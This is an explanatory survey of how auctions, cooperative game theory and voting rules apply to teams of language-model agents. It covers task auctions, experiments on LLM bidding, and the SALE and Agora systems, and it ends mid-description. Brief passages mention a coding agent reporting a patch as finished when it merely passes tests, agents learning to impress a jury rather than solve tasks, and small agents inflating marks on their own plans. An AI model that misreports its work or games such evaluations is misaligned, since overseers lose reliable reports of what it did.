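# Cooperative game theory, auctions and social choice in the design of multi-agent AI systems

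## Groups of AI agents and three theories of collective choice

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents work on a common job or do business with one another. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, with tools (such as a code editor, web search or a database) and some memory of what it has done. The idea of a multi-agent system is older than language models. In their graduate textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) define it loosely as several autonomous entities "with either diverging information or diverging interests, or both".

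A group of AI agents has to settle who does what, who gets what, and what the group as a whole will do. People faced these decisions long before machines did, and three bodies of theory deal with them. Auction theory studies buying and selling by bids. Cooperative game theory studies how teams form and how they split what they earn. Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' votes or opinions into one decision. These theories have only recently been applied to AI agents. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of work on the design of economic rules, lists rules for algorithms and language models among the developments of the last two decades. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, sort the existing research into testing models in games, improving their training, and predicting their effects on society.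 How a working team of agents should divide its labour is a separate question, and closer to the theories' original purpose.

Developers usually build such teams with an agent framework such as CrewAI, LangGraph or AutoGen, which is software for creating and connecting agents. Currently, a lead model or a fixed script makes most of the decisions.

### A software repair

Suppose the checkout of an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and the shop assigns five agents to fix the fault. A planner reads the complaint and the code, splits the job into parts and hands them out. Three coders can each write a patch, a small change to the program that should remove the fault. A tester runs a set of checks on every patch. The planner is an orchestrator, the common name for a program or agent that divides a job among others and combines their results. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică,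 Bădică and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement centralised control. They call a team heterogeneous when its agents run on different models, as these coders do.

Coder A runs on an expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. If A reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000, one attempt costs $4 plus $2, or $6. The other figures in the table are illustrative. The expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the repair, minus the cost of the attempt.

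| Coder | Cost of one attempt | Chance that the patch works | Expected gain if the repair is worth $20 | Expected gain if it is worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 90% | $12 | $3 |
| B | $3 | 70% | $11 | $4 |
| C | $1 | 40% | $7 | $3 |

The planner has to pick a coder. For a $20 repair A is the best single choice in spite of its price, and for a $10 repair B is. But the planner can also form a team, letting C try first and calling in A only when the tester rejects C's patch. With a tester that makes no mistakes, and coders whose failures have nothing to do with each other, this pair succeeds 94 times in 100 and costs $4.60 on average, which leaves an expected gain of $14.20 on a $20 repair. (Real coders may well fail on the same hard faults, and then the advantage shrinks.)

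The shop may also have capped the night's work at two million tokens, so any tokens A uses to read old code are unavailable to the tester. A's rewrite of the payment module and B's three-line fix may both pass the checks, but the shop can install only one of them. Once the fault is fixed, somebody may also ask which agent deserves the credit. B wrote the patch that was installed, but it may have worked from a test that C wrote during a failed attempt at a repair. The answer affects which agents the shop uses next time and, if the coders came from outside, who gets paid.

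Commercial products already contain teams like this. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a programming tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports a test in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run, while a lead agent with subagents found 66. Anthropic was demonstrating its own product, however, and the bug count doesn't show whether finding more bugs justified the cost of the extra agents.

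### Allocation and aggregation

Choosing a coder and choosing a patch have different structures, although they look like the same kind of decision. Choosing a coder is an allocation, which gives different things to different participants. For example, B gets the task and the tester gets 600,000 tokens, and the others cannot have what each of them receives. Choosing a patch is an aggregation, which combines many inputs into a single outcome that holds for everybody, in this case the patch that the shop installs.

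The goal of aggregating votes depends on whether the question has a right answer. Whether B's patch stops the double charge is a matter of fact, so the agents' votes on it are judgements, and a good voting rule tends to produce the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the term "procedure-independent fact", which here means that the patch works or fails however the vote goes. Whether the shop should take the small fix tonight or the rewrite next week may have no right answer. The support staff want the complaints to stop, the developers want code they can maintain, and both may know all the facts. Their votes express preferences, so they need some other reason to accept the rule, for instance that it treats all voters alike.

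Agents complicate this a little. An agent's owner is the person or organisation whose goals it should serve. If two agents with the same owner disagree about the rewrite, neither has its own stake in the result, so it is natural to read their dispute as being about what the owner would want. Each agent's view is then a judgement, even if nobody has asked the owner yet.

### What the three theories take in and give out

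Auction theory studies how bids determine one or more winners and a price. In the repair job, the bids would be the prices at which the coders offer to do the work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the outcome depends on the rules, how the bidders value the object, and what each of them knows about it. The rules determine, for example, whether bids are open or sealed and whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest. A private value is specific to one bidder, while a common value is the same for all. Most objects have elements of both. For example, companies bidding for a gas field face the same quantity of gas but have different extraction costs. Similarly, the three coders face the same fault but have different prices per token. Public agencies often buy from the lowest sealed bidder that meets their quality requirements,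 and a shop looking for a coder could do the same.

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is any subset of the agents that could work together, and the characteristic function, written *v*, gives the value that each coalition can produce by itself. For example, the planner and the tester can't repair anything without a coder, so *v* is zero for each of them alone and for the two together. Let *v* be $11 for coder B alone, $12 for B and the planner, $13 for B and the tester, and $15 for all three. These seven values are the only input, and the output is which coalitions form and how their members divide the proceeds, in this case the $15. The name "cooperative" is slightly misleading, because the theory does not assume goodwill. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge describe its subject as self-interested agents that can make binding agreements, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Teams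 of Selfish Agents*, place it between the study of cooperative teams and the study of individuals who each choose for themselves. In the lecture slides of Open Informatics' *Cooperative Game Theory* (2018), the agents first compare coalitions, then agree on one and on a division, and only then do the work, so they need contracts that will still hold when the money arrives.

Social choice theory studies rules that take one vote, ranking or judgement from each member of a group and produce one decision or ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes a vote for the first of two options as 1 and a vote for the second as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and selects the first option if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative. If the three coders vote 1, 1 and −1 on installing a patch, the sum is 1 and they install it. A weighted rule multiplies each vote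 by a number before adding. If A casts the vote against and that vote counts three times, the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 and they don't install the patch. A rule under which one fixed member always decides is called a dictatorship. In this technical sense, a team whose tester has the last word on every patch is a dictatorship.

### One owner or several

The shop may own all five agents, or it may rent its coders from three competing firms. Either way, some agents know things that others don't. The planner cannot tell in advance how hard the fault will be for a given coder, and a coder that has read the payment code has facts that the tester lacks. Economists call such knowledge private information.

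When all the agents have a single owner, the problem is to get information to the agent that can use it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown classify such cases as distributed problem solving, in which many workers share one problem and individual preferences play no part. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the agents had a common goal but lacked a shared record, and the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively.

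With several owners there is a further problem, because an owner may profit when its agent withholds or bends what it knows. A firm that rents out a coder for $3 of computing costs would rather have the shop believe that the cost is $5. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the payoff *u* of an agent as

*u* = *αs* + (1 − *α*)*c*

where *s* is the agent's private payoff, *c* is the payoff of the team, and *α*, a number from 0 to 1, measures self-interest. The shop's own agents belong near *α* = 0 and the rented coders near *α* = 1. Between the extremes lie what Hao and colleagues call mixed-motive systems, in which a designer can add payments or penalties until the behaviour that helps the team also pays best for the individual.

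A single owner may still need to consider incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that developers train agents to optimise some objective, that this objective can differ from the aim of whoever gives the orders, and that even full access to an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent. This concern is reasonable, since a coder whose training rewarded passing tests may report a patch as finished when it only passes the tests. But the shop can retrain its own coder, replace it or read its logs, which it cannot do with another owner's. Paying its own coder only moves money within the shop, unless training has made the agent respond to payment. Incentives therefore matter mainly between owners, but they can also matter between an owner and its own agents.

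Most current systems have a single owner. Bădică and colleagues suggest that many products sold as multi-agent systems are "sophisticated distributed LLM applications", with little of the autonomy that researchers in the older field had in mind. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Agents from different firms would be in roughly that situation.

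### Values, reports and rules

Suppose the three coders belong to three outside firms and, for simplicity, that every patch is certain to work. A participant's valuation is what an outcome is worth to it in money. The shop's valuation of the repair is $20, and the corresponding figures for the firms are their costs of $6, $3 and $1. Utility is what a participant gains after payment. If the shop hires B for $8, the shop's utility is 20 − 8 = $12 and the firm's is 8 − 3 = $5. The total is $17 at any price, because whatever one side loses from a change in price, the other gains. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the same calculation for a piano worth *x* to its seller and *y* to its buyer. A sale at price *p* gives the seller *p* − *x* and the buyer *y* − *p*, for a total of *y* − *x*.

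An outcome is efficient when it has the greatest total value to all participants, net of cost. If success is certain, the efficient choice is to hire C, for a total of $19. With the odds in the table and time for only one attempt, the efficient choice is to hire A. Efficiency depends on the size of the total, not on who receives it, so C's firm could charge $1.10 or $19.90 without making the outcome less efficient.

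But the shop does not know the three costs and has to ask. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory of mechanism design in 1960, described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages.

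Suppose the lowest bidder does the repair and is paid its bid. If C's firm bids its true cost of $1, it wins but makes no profit. If it expects the next bid to be $3, it does better to bid $2.90. B's firm also has reason to bid above its cost, and neither firm can see the other's bid. If C's firm bids $3.50 and B's firm bids $3.20, B's firm gets the job and the work costs $3 instead of $1, a loss of $2 in value.

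A truthful mechanism is one in which no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For example, the shop could offer a fixed price of $5, ask each firm whether it would accept, and choose at random among those that agree. The firms behind B and C would gain if chosen and the firm behind A would lose a dollar, so none of them can benefit from a false answer. But the draw may pick B even though C could do the job at a cost $2 lower, so the mechanism is truthful but not efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, credits auction and mechanism design theory with establishing the conditions under which a rule has both properties.

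Participation is voluntary when nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. The posted price meets this condition because a firm can decline it and lose nothing. A rule that orders the cheapest coder to work for 50 cents violates it, because C's firm would lose 50 cents on the repair and, being free to leave, would not bid again. The condition matters little among the shop's own agents, because the shop decides which of them run and pays for them all.

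## Auctioning a single task among agents

With a posted price, the shop can pick the wrong coder because it never compares the coders' costs. To compare them, it needs offers from the coders. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the best-known procedure by which programs can offer each other work. The procedure sets the order of the messages, but it does not set a price for the work or give anyone a reason to be honest about their costs. A designer has to turn to auction theory for those.

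### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith's setting is a network of computers that solve a problem together, for example by mapping the vehicle traffic in a large area. Some of the computers have a lot of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but can't process much. A computer with a task to hand out acts as the manager of that task, and the computer that does the work is the contractor. Any computer can play either role, or both at once for different tasks. A contract then goes through four steps:

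1. The manager announces the task. It broadcasts a brief description, the conditions that a bidder must meet, the information that a bid should contain, and a deadline. In Smith's example, computer 25 wants signal data from area A, so only computers with a sensor in that area may reply.
2. Eligible computers bid. Each one ranks the announcements it has received and, once it is idle, bids on the task it likes best. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
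3. The manager awards the contract. It ranks the bids and can accept a satisfactory one before the deadline. Computer 25 picks computer 42 and tells it which two of the three sensors to use.
4. The contractor reports. It sends interim results, a final result or both, and the manager can cancel the contract at any point.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. A manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the announcement and bidding and award the task directly.

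The protocol later became a standard of FIPA, a body that set rules for communication between software agents. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) write in *COALESCE* that it generates heavy message traffic in large systems and handles failed tasks crudely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates it for language models, with bids that give an estimated completion time, confidence level and required resources. In the repair job, the planner would announce the double charge, and each coder would reply with a bid containing all three.

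Smith left open how a bidder arrives at its bid and whether the bid is honest. The protocol provides a slot for the bidder's capabilities, but the user has to decide what goes into it and how the manager ranks the bids. The bids in the traffic example contain no price. Smith's computers cooperate and have nothing to gain from claiming a sensor they lack. But a rented coder that reports 95% confidence may be mistaken, or its owner may have inflated the figure to get the job, and the planner can't tell which from the message.

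For more than two decades, robotics researchers have used auctions to allocate tasks, usually with numerical bids. When a team has to inspect several places, each robot can bid the extra distance it would have to travel, and the lowest bid wins. This works well partly because a robot can calculate the distance from a map and one owner usually runs the whole team. A coding agent has no comparable way to calculate the work a repair will take, and the agents bidding may have different owners.

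### The second-price reverse auction

In a reverse auction the bidders are sellers, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose three agents can do a small task equally well, at costs of 4, 6 and 9 cents. Each agent sends the shop a sealed bid. The lowest bidder does the task, and the shop pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their costs, the 4-cent agent wins, receives 6 cents and makes a profit of 2 cents. The outcome is efficient because the cheapest agent does the work. If the shop also scored bids for quality, it would need a different rule.

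The rule is also truthful. Suppose an agent has cost *c* and the lowest bid among the others is *m*. The agent wins if it bids less than *m*, and is then paid *m*. If it bids *c*, it earns *m* − *c* when *m* is above *c*, and nothing when *m* is below *c*.

Suppose the agent bids above its cost, at *b* > *c*.

- If *m* is above *b*, it wins with either bid and receives *m* with either bid.
- If *m* is below *c*, it loses with either bid.
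- If *m* lies between *c* and *b*, it loses a task on which an honest bid would have earned *m* − *c*.

Suppose instead that it bids below its cost, at *b* < *c*.

- If *m* is above *c*, it wins and receives *m*, as it would have done with an honest bid.
- If *m* is below *b*, it loses with either bid.
- If *m* lies between *b* and *c*, it wins and receives less than the work costs, for a loss of *c* − *m*.

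An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it receives, so a false bid either changes nothing or makes the agent worse off, whatever the others do. With honest rivals, the 4-cent agent still receives 6 cents if it bids 5, but if it bids 7 it loses the task and its 2 cents of profit. If the 6-cent agent bids 3, it wins, receives 4 cents and loses 2. The argument also holds for ties, because an agent that ties at its true cost earns nothing whether it wins or loses. The economist William Vickrey gave this argument for sales in 1961, and the VCG rule extends the idea to several items.

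The shop pays 6 cents for work that costs the winner 4. If it instead paid the winner its own bid, the agents would bid above their costs, like the firms bidding for the repair job. Each agent's best bid under this first-price rule depends on its rivals. Suppose each agent believes that the others' costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents, and that the others reason the same way. Its best bid is then its own cost plus a third of the gap between that cost and 12. The three agents bid 6.67, 8 and 10 cents, and the shop pays 6.67 instead of 6. Averaged over all the costs the agents might have had, the shop pays the same under both rules. The second-price rule has the advantage that an agent needs to know only its own cost to choose its bid, whereas the first-price rule also requires beliefs about its rivals.

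The proof covers a single auction in which every bidder acts alone. If the 6-cent agent agrees to bid 9, the winner receives 9 cents and the two can share the extra 3. The auction also needs at least two bidders, or a maximum price that the shop sets beforehand. If two agents run on the same model and have the same cost, the winner receives exactly its cost. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that owners then have no reason to enter the auction, since they would take on some risk and earn nothing.

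### How language models bid

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao ran a second-price auction 30 times on each of two Llama models from Meta. It was an ordinary sale, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the same proof applies with the directions reversed. The three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The agent that valued it at 90 won every time on both models, so the outcome was always efficient. That agent bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials on Llama 4 Scout, but in only one on Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

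These bids did no harm because any bid above 65 beats two honest rivals. Against a rival with a value of 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction and missed a profit of 10. Albayaydh and Zhao note that checking only who won would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested more models and varied the auction rule. Three copies of a model bid against each other, each with a private value drawn at random between $0 and $49. The best bid is the bidder's full value in a second-price auction, and two-thirds of it in a first-price auction with three bidders. The table shows how far bids were from the best ones, as a percentage of the average best bid. The figures for people are reconstructed from published laboratory experiments.

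| Bidder | Error, second-price | Error, first-price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

People and three of the five models did much better under the second-price rule, which requires less calculation. People in second-price auctions mostly bid too much, while 81% of GPT-4o's errors were bids below what the item was worth to it.

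The reason seems to be that models carry over a strategy from first-price auctions. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models write a short plan before each bid. One plan by GPT-4o began "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about as often in second-price auctions (68%) as in first-price auctions (66%).

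One remedy is to replace the sealed bid with a falling price. For the three agents with costs of 4, 6 and 9 cents, the price could start at 12 and fall until only one agent remains. The 9-cent agent leaves at 9 and the 6-cent agent at 6, so the 4-cent agent does the task for 6 cents. The result is the same as with sealed bids, but an agent can see its safe choice more easily because it doesn't have to imagine what the others might bid. At a price of 7 cents, for example, the 4-cent agent would earn nothing by leaving, and it can stay without risk because it can still leave before the price drops below its cost.

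Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats in sales, where the price rises instead. With sealed bids, Gemma 3 bid $5.30 below its value on average and GPT-4o $3.30 below. With the rising price the gaps shrank to 30 and 50 cents. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had smaller gaps to begin with, improved by about 40 cents each. (GPT-5-mini was no use for this comparison in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, because it stated the correct strategy at the outset and then failed to go through the price steps.)

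Explaining the rule also helps. When the instructions added that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not how much the bidder pays, the average error in the sealed format fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Oddly, none of the 600 plans that followed this explanation repeated the point. Prompting bidders to think about what the others would do raised the error by 76 cents, which makes sense because the best bid in this auction doesn't depend on the others' bids.

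More capable models hardly need such help. Bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by an average of 3 cents. But some of these models are sensitive to wording. When Zhu and colleagues described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it wrongly treated the auction as first-price and correctly derived the best bid for that format. The two GPT-5 models bid as well as before.

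Bidding honestly is an agent's best strategy in a truthful mechanism, but the mechanism can't make the agent bid that way. The proof assumes that the bidder wants the largest profit and can work out which bid earns it, whereas a language model bids whatever its training and prompt lead it to bid. The payment rule still matters because it affects how the model's owner wants it to bid. In a second-price auction, a firm can lose but never gain from its coding agent's dishonest bids, so it has a reason to correct the agent. In a first-price auction, the firm would have a reason to teach the agent to bid above its true cost.

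A designer who controls the agents can avoid the problem by having another program compute the bids. Gemp and colleagues let language models do the work in their market but train a small separate network to estimate what a task is worth to each agent. In their second-price auctions the bid equals that estimate, and in the first-price version the network also learns how far below the estimate to bid. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, also use a trained network to set the bids when agents compete for a turn to speak. This may not be possible with a rented agent. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) compares six small reasoning models with a calculator on simple bidding problems. It points out that a company running a vendor's bidding agent can read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it.

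### Bargaining without an auction

Agents could also decide the allocation by talking. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this on the same two Llama models. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. They get 400 points in total if each takes all of the good it prefers, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

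In free conversation, the smaller model reached a deal in 90% of trials and the larger one in 93%. Two of the smaller model's three failures were actually agreements that the scoring program had missed, so its true rate was about 97%. But the deals were worth on average only 75% of the maximum for the smaller model and 76% for the larger, about the same as an even split. When the agents had to use a fixed format for offers and acceptances, all trials ended in a deal, and the averages were 76% and 84%. Albayaydh and Zhao then added a program that checked every message against the rules of the negotiation. A2A, a common standard for messages between agents, does not include such a check. With it, the results became more consistent, with averages of 78% and 83%.

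The same models did better in the auction than in bargaining, although the auction was an easier problem. A bidder only has to state one number, and the auction rule then determines the outcome. The bargainers had to discover that their tastes differed and then propose an uneven split that was good for both.

In a third experiment, three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had six rounds to agree on who would do which of five tasks. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, and that agreement reached only 52% efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the causes were the strict message format, which by mistake was the same in every condition, and the requirement that all three agents accept an identical assignment. They kept no transcripts, so they could not check. The result is therefore weak evidence about bargaining in general, but it illustrates how much harder it is to reach unanimous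 agreement than to submit a bid.

### Honest bids that are wrong

The proof also assumes that each agent knows its own cost. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their chance of success and token use on each of 93 software repairs. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. Their token estimates were far worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, predicted about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

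Such errors have a large effect on bids when the buyer pays only for success. Let *p* be the chance of success, *c* the cost of the attempt, *f* a penalty for failure and *b* the payment. The agent breaks even when *pb* = *c* + *f*(1 − *p*), so its honest bid is

*b* = (*c* + *f*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Fradkin and Krishnan set the penalty at $2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini predicted an average success rate of 93% and GPT-5.2 predicted 63%. With a cost of 4 cents, the formula gives a bid of 19 cents at 93% and $1.24 at 63%. In a simulation, each model bid alone against a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and received that price if its bid was lower. Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although they had solved the same share of tasks. A program computed the bids from the models' own predictions, so the gap did not come from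 dishonest bidding.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found much the same when models could accept or decline contracts. Their decisions were consistent with their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. Even models that had just seen themselves fail half the time predicted a success rate above 50%. Fradkin and Krishnan found that adding a model's past results to its prompt improved its predictions, but the average profit in the simulated auctions stayed at about 8 cents per task. Poor self-knowledge can even make an auction do worse than a single model, as happened on four benchmarks in *Agora* (2026) when the auction used the agents' confidence without correcting it.

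## Auctions that weigh quality against cost

A second-price reverse auction selects the cheapest agent, which is the right choice only when all the agents do the job equally well. The three coders in the repair job differ in quality. If they bid their costs of $6, $3 and $1, C wins, but its patch works only 40% of the time. On a repair worth $20, hiring C yields an expected gain of $7, compared with $12 for A.

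The shop could set a minimum standard, such as a 60% chance of success, and choose the cheapest coder that meets it. B would then win, for a gain of $11. But no single standard suits every repair. A standard of 80% would correctly pick A for the $20 repair, but it would also pick A for the $10 repair, where B is better.

### The scoring auction

In a scoring auction, each bidder offers a level of quality and a price, and the buyer announces beforehand how it will combine the two into a score. The bid with the highest score wins. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models such auctions for government purchases.

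If a working patch is worth $20 to the shop, a natural score is 20*q* − *p*, where *q* is the chance of success and *p* the price. When the coders offer to work at cost, A scores 18 − 6 = 12, B scores 14 − 3 = 11 and C scores 8 − 1 = 7. Under a first-score rule, A wins and receives the price it asked for, so it has a reason to ask for more than $6. Under a second-score rule, A wins and receives the price that would lower its score to B's 11. With A's 90% chance of success, that price is 18 − 11 = $7, so A makes a profit of $1. The argument for honest bids in a second-price auction also applies here, because A's asking price affects whether it wins but not what it receives.

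A score also tells bidders how much quality to provide. Suppose A can review its own patch for an extra $1 and raise its chance of success from 90% to 96%. On the $20 repair the review adds 1.2 points to its score at a cost of $1, so A should do it. On the $10 repair it adds only 0.6, so A should not. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, show that this choice does not depend on the competition. In their model, a single number sums up each supplier:

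*k* = the maximum over *Q* of *φ*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*)

Here *φ*(*Q*) is the number of points the rule gives for quality *Q*, and *c*(*Q*) is the supplier's cost of providing it. With the review, A's *k* on the $20 repair is 19.2 − 7 = 12.2. Bidders then compete on *k* as they would on price in an ordinary auction. Asker and Cantillon prove that buyers do strictly better with such an auction than with a price-only auction that sets a minimum quality standard.

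Che found that a buyer can gain by giving quality fewer points than it is worth. If the shop scores success at $16 instead of $20, A still wins, by 8.4 points to B's 8.2, but its price falls from $7 to $6.20. If the shop goes too low, to $14, B wins by 6.8 to 6.6, although A would do the job better. The shop would then want to break its rule and hire A, and if the coders expect that, the rule no longer influences their bids. The buyer therefore has to commit to the scoring rule in advance.

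Public agencies use scoring auctions widely. For urgent roadworks, many American states multiply the number of days a contractor needs by the daily value of the time that drivers lose, then add the result to the contractor's price. According to Asker and Cantillon, 38 states did this by 2003.

The theory assumes that the winner delivers the quality it offered. A road authority can enforce this by counting the days and penalising a late contractor, but the shop cannot check a promised 90% chance of success from a single patch, which either works or doesn't. A buyer of agents' work therefore needs another way to estimate quality. Of two recent systems, SALE has agents judge each other's plans, while Agora asks each agent how confident it is and corrects the stated confidence.

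### SALE: bidding with plans

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, describe SALE, a system in which agents bid for a task with a plan of a few steps. SALE estimates the cost of letting an agent carry out its plan as

*C* = *aπL*

where *π* is the agent's price per million tokens, *L* is the length of the plan in tokens and *a* is a weight. Long plans count as expensive because they tend to lead to long runs, although the correlation is moderate (0.39). The estimated value is

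*V* = *bH* + *g*₁*J*₁ + *g*₂*J*₂ + *g*₃*J*₃ + *g*₄*J*₄

*H* is the plan's entropy, which is high when the model had many plausible ways to continue as it wrote. *J*₁ to *J*₄ are the marks from 0 to 5 that the four agents, including the bidder, give the plan. The other letters are weights.

The agent with the lowest *C* − *V* is the provisional winner. SALE then shows any cheaper agent both winning and losing plans from up to eight similar past auctions, and that agent may revise its own plan. If the best revised plan has a lower *C* − *V* than the provisional winner's, the agent that wrote it gets the task.

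In a simple example, entropy is ignored, *a* is 0.05 and the four marks count equally, so *V* is their average. A large agent that costs $0.36 per million tokens writes a plan of 150 tokens with an average mark of 4.5. Its cost is 0.05 × 0.36 × 150 = 2.7, so its *C* − *V* is −1.8. A small agent that costs $0.05 per million tokens writes 200 tokens with an average mark of 1.5. Its *C* − *V* is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which leaves the large agent ahead. The small agent then revises its plan to 240 tokens and earns an average mark of 2.5. Its *C* − *V* falls to 0.6 − 2.5 = −1.9, and it takes the task. The jury still prefers the large agent's plan, but the plan's lead of 2.0 in marks is smaller than its extra cost of 2.1.

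Alazraki and colleagues set the weights on 156 practice tasks to minimize the worst *C* − *V* of any chosen plan. This objective doesn't include whether a plan led to a right answer, although they used accuracy on practice tasks to decide which signals to include. The memory also records which plans won auctions rather than which worked, because there is often no reliable way to check the answers. An agent could therefore learn to impress the jury without getting better at the task.

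The test used four Qwen3 models (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters) on 753 tasks, made up of 354 searches and 399 coding problems. Each task had taken people between a few seconds and an hour. The smallest model was about 90% as accurate as the largest on the easiest tasks but only 21% as accurate on the hardest, so the choice of model mattered.

SALE relied on the largest agent 52% less than a system that always uses it, and lowered cost by 35%. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on search and 2.7 on coding. The table compares SALE with four routers, programs that send each task to one of several models. WTP looks up similar past tasks, CARROT and TO-Router use a trained classifier, and FrugalGPT runs one agent after another until a checker accepts an answer. The last row shows what a router with perfect hindsight would achieve. Prices are per million tokens.

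| System | Search: accuracy | Search: price | Coding: accuracy | Coding: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| WTP | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TO-Router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| Perfect hindsight | 77.9% | $0.07 | 68.4% | $0.08 |

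SALE can beat its largest agent because that agent sometimes fails on tasks that a smaller one solves, and the plans often show why. One question was about a legal settlement received by the subject of "Son of al Qaeda". The 32B agent planned to check whether the title was a mistake for "Son of Sam", an unrelated case, and answered incorrectly, while the 8B agent planned to find out what the title referred to and answered correctly.

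The gains are modest, however, at about 12 more correct answers on search and 11 on coding. SALE's five runs differed only in the order of the tasks, so the reported significance tests don't show how much the result depends on which tasks were chosen. The 35% saving is in the average price per token, and the total cost also depends on how many tokens the chosen agents use. SALE could also assign tasks better, since the 4B agent would have succeeded in 61% of the searches that SALE gave to the 32B agent.

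Alazraki and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which ones matter. When the removed part was a term in the formula, they refitted the weights.

| Version | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Full SALE | 67.3% | 61.1% |
| No memory | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| No price | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| No plan length | 66.0% | 58.7% |
| No entropy | 65.5% | 59.1% |
| No jury | 63.7% | 59.9% |
| Jury without the bidder's own mark | 64.1% | 58.8% |
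| Only the bidder's own mark | 63.2% | 48.7% |

Every part of SALE helps, and the memory does no harm despite what it records. Oddly, removing the price term barely changed the cost, which went from $0.21 to $0.23 on search and from $0.27 to $0.26 on coding. Accuracy fell most when agents marked only their own plans, by more than 12 points on coding, because small agents tend to give themselves high marks and so won tasks they couldn't do. Having one of the four agents mark every plan, including its own, worked much better, and accuracy on coding was then 59.0% to 60.5%, depending on which agent did the marking.

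### Agora: bidding with confidence

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, who built *Agora*, rely on exactly this kind of self-assessment, but correct it before use. A planner splits a question into at most four steps and may merge closely connected ones. For each resulting unit of work, Agora asks every suitable agent for a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence. It then computes the bid

*b* = *p*^*γ* − *βK*

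where *p* is the corrected confidence, *γ* is a power between 0 and 1, *K* is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines the agent's price and slowness, and *β* sets how much cost matters. The highest bid wins.

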